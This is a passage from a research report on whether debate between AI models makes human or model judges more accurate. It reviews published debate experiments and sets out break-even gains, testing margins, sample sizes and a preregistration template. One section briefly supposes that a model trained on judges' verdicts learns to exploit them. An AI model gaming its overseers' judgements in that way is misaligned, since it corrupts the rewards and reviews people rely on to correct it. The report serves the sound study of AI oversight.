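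The judge's time will often be the largest expense when the judge is human, but running the debaters may be the largest when the judge is a model. As a made-up example, suppose writing a solution takes 10 units of computation, judging it takes 1, and a critique takes another 10. Debate then takes 21 units, compared with 11 without the critique, a ratio of 1.9. With a baseline accuracy of 60%, the required gain is 3.8 points under the squared rule or 9.1 under the proportional one. Adding rebuttals would take more computation.

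A count of model calls would miss some of the compute used in training. To keep debate training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. As a result, debate took longer than the baseline to reach its peak. If progress were proportional to the learning rate and to the solver's share of the batch, debate would need about eight times as many steps (own calculation), although the real increase could be much smaller.

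A fair comparison requires giving the baseline the same resources as the method being tested. Elasky and colleagues did this on programming problems by adding a second, independent consultant to the baseline, but debate still did better. This suggests that the critic in debate contributed something that more computation for the baseline could not.

Adding these costs together can change whether the required gain is positive or negative. Suppose a reviewer who earns $30 an hour takes ten minutes to check an agent's work unaided, and waiting costs $12 an hour. Each verdict then costs $5 in wages and $2 in delay, or $7 in total. With debate, the debaters take three minutes and use $1 of computation, and the reviewer then needs only five minutes. A verdict costs $2.50 in wages, $1 in computation and $1.60 in delay, or $5.10 in total. From a baseline of 75%, debate could be 3.7 points less accurate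 and still break even under the squared rule (own example). If the reviewer needed fifteen minutes to read the debate, a verdict would cost $12.10, and debate would have to be about 8 points more accurate to break even.

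## Comparing the required gain with the gains measured so far

A laboratory that has worked out its required gain needs to know whether any method has produced a gain that large with similar judges and questions. In published experiments, the effect of debate on judge accuracy has ranged from a loss of about 25 percentage points to a gain of 28. Much of that variation comes from differences in how much the judge knew beforehand.

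### Early gains on stories the judge could not read

Most early experiments used the QuALITY questions about long passages, and only the debaters could read the whole passage. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a passage wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make other people more accurate. Adding a second round of counter-arguments made no difference either (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

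A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a positive result on the same dataset. Its 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. Debaters could reveal short quotes that the software verified, and judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage, with judges right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy.

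*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) did find a gain with AI debaters. For each argument, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts and a second model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time with only the question, 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate. Language-model judges were right 48%, 54% and 76% of the time in the same three conditions.

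Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to win debates against copies of itself, which made the judge more accurate. They also separated the effect of hearing both sides from the effect of debate. On their harder questions, the judge was right 56.7% of the time after one consultancy, 62.0% after reading two separate consultancies that argued for opposite answers, and 65.7% after a debate. Hearing a case for each answer therefore accounted for more than half of debate's 9-point advantage over a single consultant on these questions, and for almost all of its advantage on the easier ones (own calculations).

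### One critique when the judge can see everything

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues is weak evidence that debate helps judges who have the same information as the debaters, because only one of the four judges improved significantly. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), while debate made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, both did better without debate.

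Elasky and colleagues give the most detailed account of when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model defends its own solution, a copy of that model criticizes it, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline, consultancy, has no critic. They used 976 programming problems and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from coloured grids.

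They report gains in macro-F1, which is harder to inflate than accuracy by giving the same verdict every time. F1 scores one kind of verdict, such as "wrong":

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

A hit is a wrong solution that the judge calls wrong, a false alarm is a correct solution that the judge calls wrong, and a miss is a wrong solution that the judge accepts. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "wrong" and the F1 for "correct". Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them has 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 44%, because its F1 for "wrong" is zero. A judge that accepts 72 of the correct solutions and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones has 82% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 71%, so a small gain in accuracy can come with a much larger gain in macro-F1 (own example).

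The table gives the gains in macro-F1 points, with 95% intervals. The third column compares full debate with consultancy. The fourth compares a judge who sees the solution and one critique with a judge who sees only the solution. The last column converts the fourth into J (own calculations).

| Debater and judge | Task | Full debate | One critique | Change in J from one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
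| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 18.5 (14.6 to 22.5) | +0.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 17.7 (7.4 to 27.9) | +0.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 14.0 (3.6 to 24.0) | +0.25 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 (−3.9 to 0.8) | −0.04 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 2.3 (−1.0 to 5.7) | +0.04 |

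A rise of 0.37 in J equals about 18 points of balanced accuracy, so in these experiments a point of macro-F1 corresponded to roughly a point of balanced accuracy. A laboratory that has stated its required gain in J can use the last column directly.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw the later speeches. A laboratory that needs one verdict per answer can therefore drop the rebuttals. They may still be useful in training, where an extra turn helped a weakened judge in the mathematics experiment.

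### What the critic and the judge must be able to do

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1. In the two pairings with no gain, the critic was at most 0.7 points ahead of the unaided judge. A laboratory can therefore estimate debate's likely gain before running any debates, by comparing the critic's score with that of a judge who sees only the solution.

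The judge must also check the critic's objections. In the successful pairings, judges did their own check in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they gave after a debate. In the other two pairings, the critic's presence seemed to discourage checking. The gpt-oss judge did its own check in 82% of its correct verdicts after a consultancy but 31% after a debate, where it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 67% and 53%.

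Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether one matters more. Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a hypothesis because it rests on five pairings. They ruled out a simpler explanation, that debate works wherever models are better at checking solutions than at writing them. Models were better at checking in all five pairings, including the two with no gain.

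A better judge or prompt can also shrink debate's gain over consultancy. For the first pairing in the table, a simpler judge prompt reduced the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the more robust estimate. With the original prompt and the 122-billion-parameter model as judge, the gain was 3.3 points (0.8 to 5.8). With both changes, it was 1.9 points (−0.5 to 4.4). The gain shrank because consultancy rose from 69% to as much as 82%, while debate stayed at about 84%. A laboratory considering debate should therefore find out how much it would cost to get the same improvement from a better judge or prompt.

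### How small a gain the null results rule out

Elasky and colleagues calculated the smallest true gain that they had an 80% chance of detecting in each of the two pairings with no significant gain. This is roughly

smallest detectable gain = 2.8 × standard error

The multiplier of 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, and 0.84, which gives the 80% chance of detecting the gain. The standard errors were about 1.2 and 1.7 points, so the study could reliably detect gains of about 3.3 points in the gpt-oss pairing and 4.6 in the smaller Qwen pairing. The study concludes that debate gave no gain larger than about 3 to 5 points, so a smaller gain is still possible.

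If a laboratory needs a gain of 5 points, both pairings clearly fall short, because their intervals end at 3.7 and 3.1 points. If it needs 2 points, the results don't settle whether either pairing is good enough. A study would need about 11 times as many problems, or more than 10,000, to detect a 1-point gain in the gpt-oss pairing with the same reliability (own calculation).

### Human judges and weaker models in 2026

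Carro and colleagues tested people and language models on the same debates about unfamiliar technology, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters. One debate was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them. Each person gave a verdict before and after either reading a debate or questioning a consultant.

In the main experiment, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a gain of 16.3 points with an interval from about 7 to 26 (own calculation). Accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among the 80 people who talked to a consultant.

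The 16-point gain probably overstates debate's effect, because that group began well below chance. In two other experiments, people also gave a second verdict after reading a debate and before discussing it with anyone. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 points in a group of 127 and by 3.8 points in a group of 105. Pooling all three groups gives a rise from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of about 10 points with an interval from 5 to 16 (own calculation). Consultancy's failure to improve accuracy is uncertain, because the interval for its effect runs from about −17 to +12 points. Final accuracy was 9 points higher after a debate than after a consultancy, but the interval for that difference also includes zero (own calculations).

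Most of the language models did not improve. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change. None of the three small open models improved, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Several of the larger models already got most of the answers right at the start. Gemini 3 Flash began at 92.9%, so it could have gained only about 7 points. GPT-5.2's gain of 5.6 points eliminated more than a third of its errors (own calculation).

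To give the models more room to improve, Carro and colleagues told half of them to hold a true belief about the topic and half a false one. GPT-4o then gained 7 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 10, but Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did not improve significantly. These results are hard to interpret because the models were also told to revise the belief if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have been following instructions.

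The highest accuracy for people came from confidence-weighted votes in groups of three, which rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Simple majority votes gained about as much, 19.4 points, so the weighting did not increase the benefit of debate. The gain for panels of three models with weighted votes, from 52.5% to 55.3%, was not significant. Requiring such panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

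### Why gains from hidden information may not transfer

The table compares these results. Starred intervals are this report's calculations from published counts, percentages or p-values, with verdicts treated as independent. A dash means no interval is given here.

| Study | Judges | What the judge lacked | Baseline | Gain from debate, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one and two rounds | People | The full passage | No arguments | None found | – |
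| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People | The story | Consultancy, 74% | 10 | 0 to 20* |
| Khan and colleagues | People | The story | Judge alone, 60% | 28 | – |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | The story | Judge alone, 48% | 28 | – |
| Arnesen and colleagues, harder questions | Model | The story | Consultancy, 57% | 9 | – |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Models | The article | Judge alone | Positive for three of four judges | – |
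| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Models | Nothing | Judge alone | Small, none or negative | – |
| Rahman and colleagues | People | Nothing hidden | Consultancy, 60% | 10 | 4 to 16* |
| Elasky and colleagues, three pairings | Models | Nothing | Consultancy | 14 to 16 (macro-F1) | 6 to 26 across pairings |
| Elasky and colleagues, two pairings | Models | Nothing | Consultancy | −0.2 to 1.4 (macro-F1) | −3.4 to 3.7 across pairings |
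| Carro and colleagues, three groups pooled | People | Specialist knowledge | Own earlier verdict, 48.5% | 10 | 5 to 16* |

The 28-point gains came from judges who began with almost no relevant evidence. In the debates of Michael and colleagues, 91% of judges' initial estimates were within 5 points of 50–50, because the judges could not work out what happens in a story they had not read. A genuine quote from the story can then settle the question. If the judge has already read everything, debaters can help only by pointing out something the judge overlooked and is able to check, such as an input that makes a program fail.

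A judge who could read the source would often do better without the debate. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, a model judge was right 92.5% of the time when given the story and 75.6% of the time after a debate. A laboratory that can show its judge the source would lose about 17 percentage points of accuracy by holding a debate instead (own calculation).

A judge who can't read the story is much like a reviewer with ten minutes to check a million lines of code, which is a common situation. An AI that quotes the decisive lines could help that reviewer a great deal. The gain measured with hidden passages should carry over to the extent that real judges lack evidence that a debater can quote and the judge can trust. Suppose debate raises accuracy from 50% to 85% on questions where the judge lacks a decisive passage and has no effect on the rest. If one in five real questions lacks such a passage,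 the average gain is 7 percentage points rather than 35 (own example).

The people in Carro and colleagues' experiments fall somewhere in between, because nobody hid a document from them but they were unfamiliar with the topics. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, which would explain why the people gained from debate and well-informed models mostly did not.

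For a laboratory whose judges can see everything, a required gain of 20 points is larger than any in these studies. Human judges have gained 10 points on unfamiliar topics, as have model judges helped by a critic clearly better than the judge. A gain of 3 points is modest, but most of these studies were too small to confirm one.

### A small gain that grows can be worth more research

A gain measured with today's debaters may change with later ones. Suppose a laboratory needs a gain of 10 points. Method A gains 3 points now and 2 more with each generation of debaters, while method B gains 8 points regardless of generation. After four generations, A's gain reaches 11 points. Further research on A could therefore lead the laboratory to adopt it, while further research on B would mostly confirm that it falls short. If the laboratory needed only 6 points, it should adopt B now (own example).

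Khan and colleagues found growth of this kind. They made 20 debaters of varying strength from four language models and gave each an Elo rating based on how often a judge sided with it. They also rated each debater separately when it argued for right answers and for wrong ones. When a debater argues against an equally strong copy of itself,

judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−A/400))

where A is the rating for right answers minus the rating for wrong ones. Greater persuasiveness alone doesn't help the judge, since both sides have it. Accuracy rises only if A grows, from 64% at 100 points to 76% at 200 and 85% at 300 (own calculations). In their experiments, more persuasive debaters did have a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer, and judges were more accurate.

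Kenton and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with five debaters and a wider range of tasks. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's strength. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate on tasks with a hidden article and made little difference on other tasks. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts raised a debater's rating without significantly improving accuracy.

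The evidence for growth is therefore strongest where the judge lacks information. A laboratory could reasonably use that evidence to justify more research on reviewers who have no time to read their sources. There is still little evidence of growth for judges who see all the information.

Researchers should also measure growth against a baseline that doesn't change with the debaters, such as the accuracy of the judge working alone. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. This is partly a result of assigning sides, because a judge who is always persuaded by a consultant assigned the wrong answer half the time will be right exactly 50% of the time. Debate's advantage over consultancy can therefore widen even if debate doesn't improve. The same caution applies to Michael and colleagues' results, where debate trailed consultancy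 by 2 points with GPT-4 and led by 10 with skilled people. They also added the consultancies and the AI debaters partway through the project, so differences in the judges' experience may explain part of the gap between those two results.

Growth in the gain is harder to measure than a single gain. A study might measure the gain with weak debaters on one set of questions and with strong debaters on another. If each estimate has a margin of error of 6 points, the margin for the difference is about 8.5 points, so even a rise from 3 points to 11 could be chance (own calculation). Using the same questions and the same judge for every debater reduces the margin.

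### Deciding whether to continue

The bar for continuing research should be a projected gain:

projected gain = present gain + growth per generation × generations until use

The laboratory should project the gain using the lowest and highest plausible values. If the required gain lies between the two projections, another study could change the decision. If even the highest projection is below the required gain, the laboratory should stop or redesign the method. If the lowest projection is above it, the laboratory can plan for adoption and spend its research money on something else.

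Suppose debate now raises judge accuracy by 3 points, with a plausible range of 0 to 6, and this gain changes by between −1 and 3 points per generation. In two generations, the gain could be anywhere from −2 to 12 points, so more research makes sense if the laboratory needs 6. Suppose another method raises accuracy by 8 points, with a range of 7 to 9, and its gain changes by between −0.5 and 0.5 points per generation. Its projected gain after two generations is 6 to 10 points, so a laboratory that needs 12 should stop researching it. Both examples were invented for this report.

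The next study must also be worth its price. If the study costs $50,000 and adopting a good enough method would be worth $1 million, the study needs at least a 5% chance of leading the laboratory to adopt a good enough method it would otherwise have rejected (own example).

A disappointing result may reflect the experiment or the judge instead of the method. Before stopping, a laboratory should make these checks.

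| Check | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Does the interval exclude the required gain? | Run a larger study |
| Did the judge have room to improve by that much? | Use harder questions |
| Is the answer key right where careful debaters dispute it? | Correct the key and score the verdicts again |
| Does the judge improve after reading a critique that an expert has confirmed? | Train the judge or use a stronger one |
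| Is the critic better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones? | Find a better critic |
| Does the judge check what the critic claims? | Change the judge's instructions or training |

If the confirmed critique doesn't improve the judge's accuracy, the judge is too weak to use good help, and a null result is little evidence about debate. Gemma 7B may have been such a judge in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, since debate didn't help it even on the reading tasks. But it did best when it could read the article itself, so it could make some use of evidence. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions rather than judge debates, and they suggest training models to judge.

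A null result can also occur because the judge already does well without help. In Elasky and colleagues' study, the gpt-oss judge scored 79% when given only the solution, compared with 66% for the Qwen judge that benefited most from a critique. The gpt-oss judge's critic was slightly worse than the judge itself, so a stronger critic might have revealed a benefit, but a stronger judge would not have.

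The answer key is worth checking because a critic can win by truthfully pointing out that a correct program will fail a faulty test. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, judges accepted 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to flaws in the benchmark, and a later review flagged problems in 57% of its 1,140 tasks.

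A redesign should address the cause that the checks identify. Parrish and colleagues added a round after their first null result, but the number of rounds made little difference in later experiments by Khan, Kenton, Arnesen, Elasky and their respective colleagues. Michael and colleagues changed several things at once, including the debaters' skill and the judge's role, and got a gain that a laboratory would have missed if it had abandoned debate in 2022.

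If a method passes every check but its highest projected gain is below the required gain, the laboratory should stop work on it for that use. It should reconsider only if the required gain falls, perhaps because the method becomes cheaper, or if new debaters or judges make the old measurements poor predictors of the method's gain.

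## Fixing the number before a study and reading the result

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with rewards from human judges, who accept or reject its answers. Half the answers are correct. With consultancy, a judge spends ten minutes on each answer and is right 70% of the time. Debate would take twenty minutes per answer, and the judges' time is nearly the whole cost. The laboratory must decide how much more accurate debate has to make the judges to be worth using. This study is invented, and its figures are my own calculations.

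### Choosing between 8.3 points and 20

The break-even rules for the cost of judging disagree widely here, with a price ratio of 2 and a baseline of 70%:

squared rule: (√2 − 1) × (70 − 50) = 8.3 points

proportional rule: (2 − 1) × (70 − 50) = 20 points

For training rewards, the squared rule is the better guide if noisy verdicts force the model to learn in smaller steps, and the proportional rule is better if they don't. Human verdicts are scarce, and each update would use only a few of them, so the laboratory expects noise to limit the step size and leans towards 8.3 points.

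The laboratory can test that expectation before it recruits anyone, using questions with known answers and a program that supplies verdicts with random errors. One training run gets 20,000 verdicts that are right 70% of the time, and another gets 10,000 that are right 78.3% of the time. The laboratory tunes the step size separately for each run. If the two models perform equally well, the squared rule fits. If the model with more verdicts is clearly better, the required gain is above 8.3 points, and a further run with 10,000 verdicts at 90% accuracy would show whether the required gain is as high as 20 points.

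Fixing the number first could make the main study unnecessary. Debate has raised human judges' accuracy by about 10 points when no documents were hidden from them, so a laboratory that needs a 20-point gain has little reason to expect success.

Even if the trial supports the squared rule, the laboratory has to allow for a model that learns to exploit its judges. It has no evidence that human judges would lose more or less accuracy under debate than under consultancy, so it assumes equal losses and keeps 8.3 points as its main figure. Equal losses would lower the requirement slightly, because a less accurate baseline is easier to beat. The laboratory also calculates a range for the lead debate needs before training, from 4.0 points if consultancy loses 3 points during training and debate loses none, to 11.3 points if the reverse happens.

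The laboratory records all this, with its reasons, before it collects any data. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) uses a similar example, in which a school district testing a reading app decides before the study that a gain of less than 0.2 standard deviations would not justify the licences and the teachers' time. The paper separates claims that people often treat as one, including that the app raises scores, that any gain is too small to matter, and that the district should buy it. The laboratory likewise needs to say in advance which result would lead it to adopt debate.

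### Testing against a margin

The laboratory wants to know whether the true gain is above or below 8.3 points, so it tests against 8.3, called the margin, instead of zero. A minimum-effect test checks whether the data rule out all gains of 8.3 points or less, while an equivalence test checks whether they rule out larger gains. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) describes the usual equivalence test as having a lower limit too. The laboratory needs only the upper limit, because it would reject debate whether the gain was too small or negative.

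All these tests come down to where the interval lies.

| Observed gain | 95% interval | Against zero | Against 8.3 points | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +12 | 9 to 15 | Significant | Entirely above | Debate meets the requirement |
| +4 | 1 to 7 | Significant | Entirely below | Keep consultancy |
| +5 | −3 to 13 | Not significant | On both sides | None yet |

The 4-point gain has a p-value of about 0.009, so a paper could truthfully report that debate improves judge accuracy. But at double the price, the laboratory would get about 28% less value for its money than from consultancy. The 5-point gain looks slightly better but is much less informative, because debate may do nothing or may help 1.5 times as much as the laboratory needs. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises researchers to call such a result inconclusive. It also warns them not to write that there was "no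 effect", even when an equivalence test succeeds, and tells them to state the margin wherever they summarise the finding.

Allowing for exploitation makes the two clear results less conclusive. If the true requirement is 11.3 points, it falls inside the interval from 9 to 15, so that result no longer shows whether the improvement is large enough. The same is true of the interval from 1 to 7 if the requirement is 4.0. In either case, the laboratory should run a training trial next.

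If debate took less time than consultancy, the laboratory would need a non-inferiority test, which checks that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a stated amount. Suppose debate took five minutes instead of twenty. The squared rule would then allow debate to be up to 5.9 points less accurate. The inconclusive result, +5 with an interval from −3 to 13, would now pass because the whole interval is above −5.9.

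Researchers differ over the width of the interval. A one-sided test with a 5% error rate corresponds to a 90% interval. In *When are scientific findings deemed practically or theoretically relevant?*, Riesthuis and Cribbie (2025) accept that width when only one direction matters. They recommend 95% for a two-sided minimum-effect test, because a 90% interval can produce too many false positives when the margin is small. The laboratory uses 95%, which is stricter than necessary, and chooses it in advance. The timing matters more than the width, because a result close to the margin could pass with one width and fail with the other.

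### How many judgements the study needs

For two groups of independent judgements, an 80% chance of a clear result requires roughly

judgements per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies with consultancy and debate, and d is the distance between the true gain and the value that the study has to rule out.

| What the study must show | If the true gain is | Judgements per group |
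|---|---|---|
| The gain is not zero | 8.3 points | 430 |
| The gain is not zero | 4 points | 1,970 |
| The gain is above 8.3 points | 12 points | 2,030 |
| The gain is below 8.3 points | 4 points | 1,720 |
| The gain is below 8.3 points | 0 points | 480 |

For a gain of 8.3 points, a standard sample-size calculator gives 430. A study of that size can usually detect that such a gain is not zero, but its interval would extend about 6 points on either side of the observed gain, so any result between about 2 and 14 points would leave open whether debate meets the requirement. To show that a true gain of 12 points is large enough, the laboratory needs nearly five times as many judgements, which would take about 1,000 hours instead of 215.

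Riesthuis and Cribbie found this mistake to be common. They reviewed 42 psychology articles that used minimum-effect tests. Of the 30 power analyses (calculations of the sample size needed), only 7 were for the kind of test the researchers then ran.

If the true gain is exactly at the margin of 8.3 points, neither test can correctly show that it is above or below the margin, whatever the sample size. But the laboratory then breaks even whichever option it chooses, so it would lose little by choosing wrongly.

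All these figures assume independent judgements, and oversight studies rarely have them. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, each participant judged an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies. Some people are better judges than others, so ten verdicts from one person carry less information than one verdict from each of ten people. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

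1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of verdicts per judge and ρ is the correlation between verdicts from the same judge. With 8.8 verdicts each and a correlation of 0.05, the 430 judgements become about 600. Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each person a single debate. This also stopped one debate from influencing the verdict on the next, but it requires many more recruits.

Repeated questions cause a similar problem. Suppose debate helps a lot on some questions and does harm on others, and its true effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions. With 200 questions, the average gain is uncertain by about 2.8 points in each direction, even if thousands of people judge every question, and only adding questions would reduce that uncertainty. When both judges and questions repeat, simple formulas become unreliable. A laboratory can instead simulate the whole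 study many times and count how often the interval lies entirely above the margin. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* takes this approach.

### The same result in a long chain or a danger screen

Suppose the study finds the 12-point gain, and a colleague proposes using debate to supervise a ten-step plan in which one wrong verdict ruins the outcome. Judges with 82% accuracy get all ten steps right 14% of the time, compared with 3% at 70% accuracy. That is a large improvement, but the plan still usually fails. For a 90% chance of success, judges would need about 99% accuracy on each step, which is a gain of 29 of the 30 points possible from the 70% baseline.

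If the laboratory can collect several votes on each step and the voters' errors are independent, cost is again the deciding factor. The fuller voting formula requires a gain of 7.5 points, so debate passes with the 12-point result and fails with the 4-point one, as it did for training rewards. If voters share errors, the laboratory needs to know how often most verdicts on a step are wrong. The study would have to collect many verdicts on each question to measure this, which changes the design as well as the margin.

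Long chains also make it risky to dismiss a small loss. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) rules out effects above certain sizes in a process with six rounds of revision, and cautions that smaller effects could still build up over repeated runs. A loss of 1 point per verdict may not matter in a single decision, but it would reduce the success rate of an otherwise perfect 50-step chain from 100% to 61%.

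Screening a million outputs for ten dangerous ones, as in the earlier example, requires a different margin, a miss rate of about 0.1% at a stated rate of false alarms. If judges err equally often on dangerous and harmless outputs, 82% accuracy under debate means they miss 18% of the dangerous ones. Their chance of missing at least one of the ten is 86%, compared with 97% under consultancy. The laboratory should use neither method as its only safeguard, although the same data justified using debate for training.

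The study described here had equal numbers of right and wrong answers and reported overall accuracy, so even a much larger version would not show whether judges meet the standard for screening.

### Common mistakes

Choosing the margin after seeing the data lets people reach whatever conclusion they want, but it still happens. Of the 60 margins in Riesthuis and Cribbie's review, 10% were set after the study, the timing of another 17% was unclear, and 29% had no justification.

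Researchers who have not set a margin can still report which effect sizes their data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* gives the smallest margin that each result would have passed and describes it as a limit on the size of the effect, not as a finding that the effect is negligible. For the 4-point result, a laboratory could report that the data rule out gains above 7 points and let readers compare that limit with their own requirements.

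A related problem is that repeatedly checking the data and stopping when the result looks favorable produces more false positives. In a simulation by Patra and Jha, checking 100 times for a p-value below 0.05 produced a false positive in 37.6% of studies with no real effect. A method designed for repeated checks reduced this to 2.2%.

Copying a published effect is even more common, accounting for a quarter of the margins in Riesthuis and Cribbie's review. A laboratory that took its margin from the 10-point advantage of Rahman and colleagues would reject a 9-point gain that more than paid for itself in the invented study. Pilot results can be just as unhelpful. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a study that was supposed to base its sample size on pilot effects, but these were close to zero and implied an impossibly large sample. The researchers instead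 sought a sample that could detect a meaningful change in cooperation, and tested against a margin of 5% of the money each participant could contribute.

Conventional effect sizes have the same weakness. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) suggests planning for a standardised effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when a field has no benchmarks. From a 70% baseline, that is a gain of about 14 to 18 points, roughly double what the invented laboratory needs. Carro and colleagues planned their study around a conventional "medium" effect, which required 200 participants across ten groups. They recruited more, but with 92 people in the main debate group and 80 in consultancy, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference in final accuracy only if the true difference was about 21 points (own calculation).

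The budget is a poor source for the margin too. *Sample Size Justification* observes that researchers almost always face resource constraints but rarely evaluate them explicitly. With 100 judgements per group, the invented laboratory could reliably detect only gains of about 16 points or more. If it made 16 its requirement, it would reject a debate protocol that raised accuracy by 12 points and was well worth the money. The laboratory should keep the margin at 8.3 points and either admit that it can't afford a study large enough to test for that gain or look for a partner to share the cost.

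Finally, a laboratory may report one required gain for a method that people will use in several ways. If the paper includes only "we required 8.3 points", readers may apply the number to long chains and screening, where it isn't valid.

### A template for preregistration

Preregistering a study means publishing its plan before collecting data. Cook and colleagues ask researchers to report the main outcome, the target difference, the expected result in the comparison group, the significance level and the power, and to check how much the sample size depends on these assumptions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting framework for AI evaluations, also covers optional stopping, multiple comparisons and judgements that are not independent. The template below combines these items with the choices specific to oversight. Its entries are for the invented study and assume six verdicts per judge.

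| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Use of the verdicts | Rewards for training |
| Decision | Whether to replace consultancy with debate |
| Baseline | Consultancy in which the AI chooses its side, expected accuracy 70% |
| Measure | Accuracy with half the answers correct, plus both error rates and J |
| Cost per verdict | 10 minutes for consultancy, 20 for debate |
| Required gain | 8.3 points, from the squared rule, which a training trial with simulated verdicts supported |
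| Allowance for exploitation | None on balance; plausible losses put the requirement between 4.0 and 11.3 points |
| Sample | 2,540 verdicts per group, for an 80% chance of showing that a true gain of 12 points exceeds 8.3, assuming a correlation of 0.05 between one judge's verdicts |
| Questions | How many, where they come from, who checked the answers, and how much debate's effect might vary between them |
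| Analysis | One main comparison, with a 95% interval that allows for repeated judges and questions |
| Stopping rule | No analysis until all the verdicts are in |
| If the interval is entirely above 8.3 | Run a training trial, and adopt debate if its advantage lasts |
| If the interval is entirely below 8.3 | Keep consultancy, unless the gain could still meet the 4.0-point requirement; in that case, run a training trial |
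| If the interval includes 8.3 | Keep consultancy for now, and collect more data only if the answer is worth the cost |
| Uses not covered | Long chains and screening for dangerous outputs, which need their own margins and studies |
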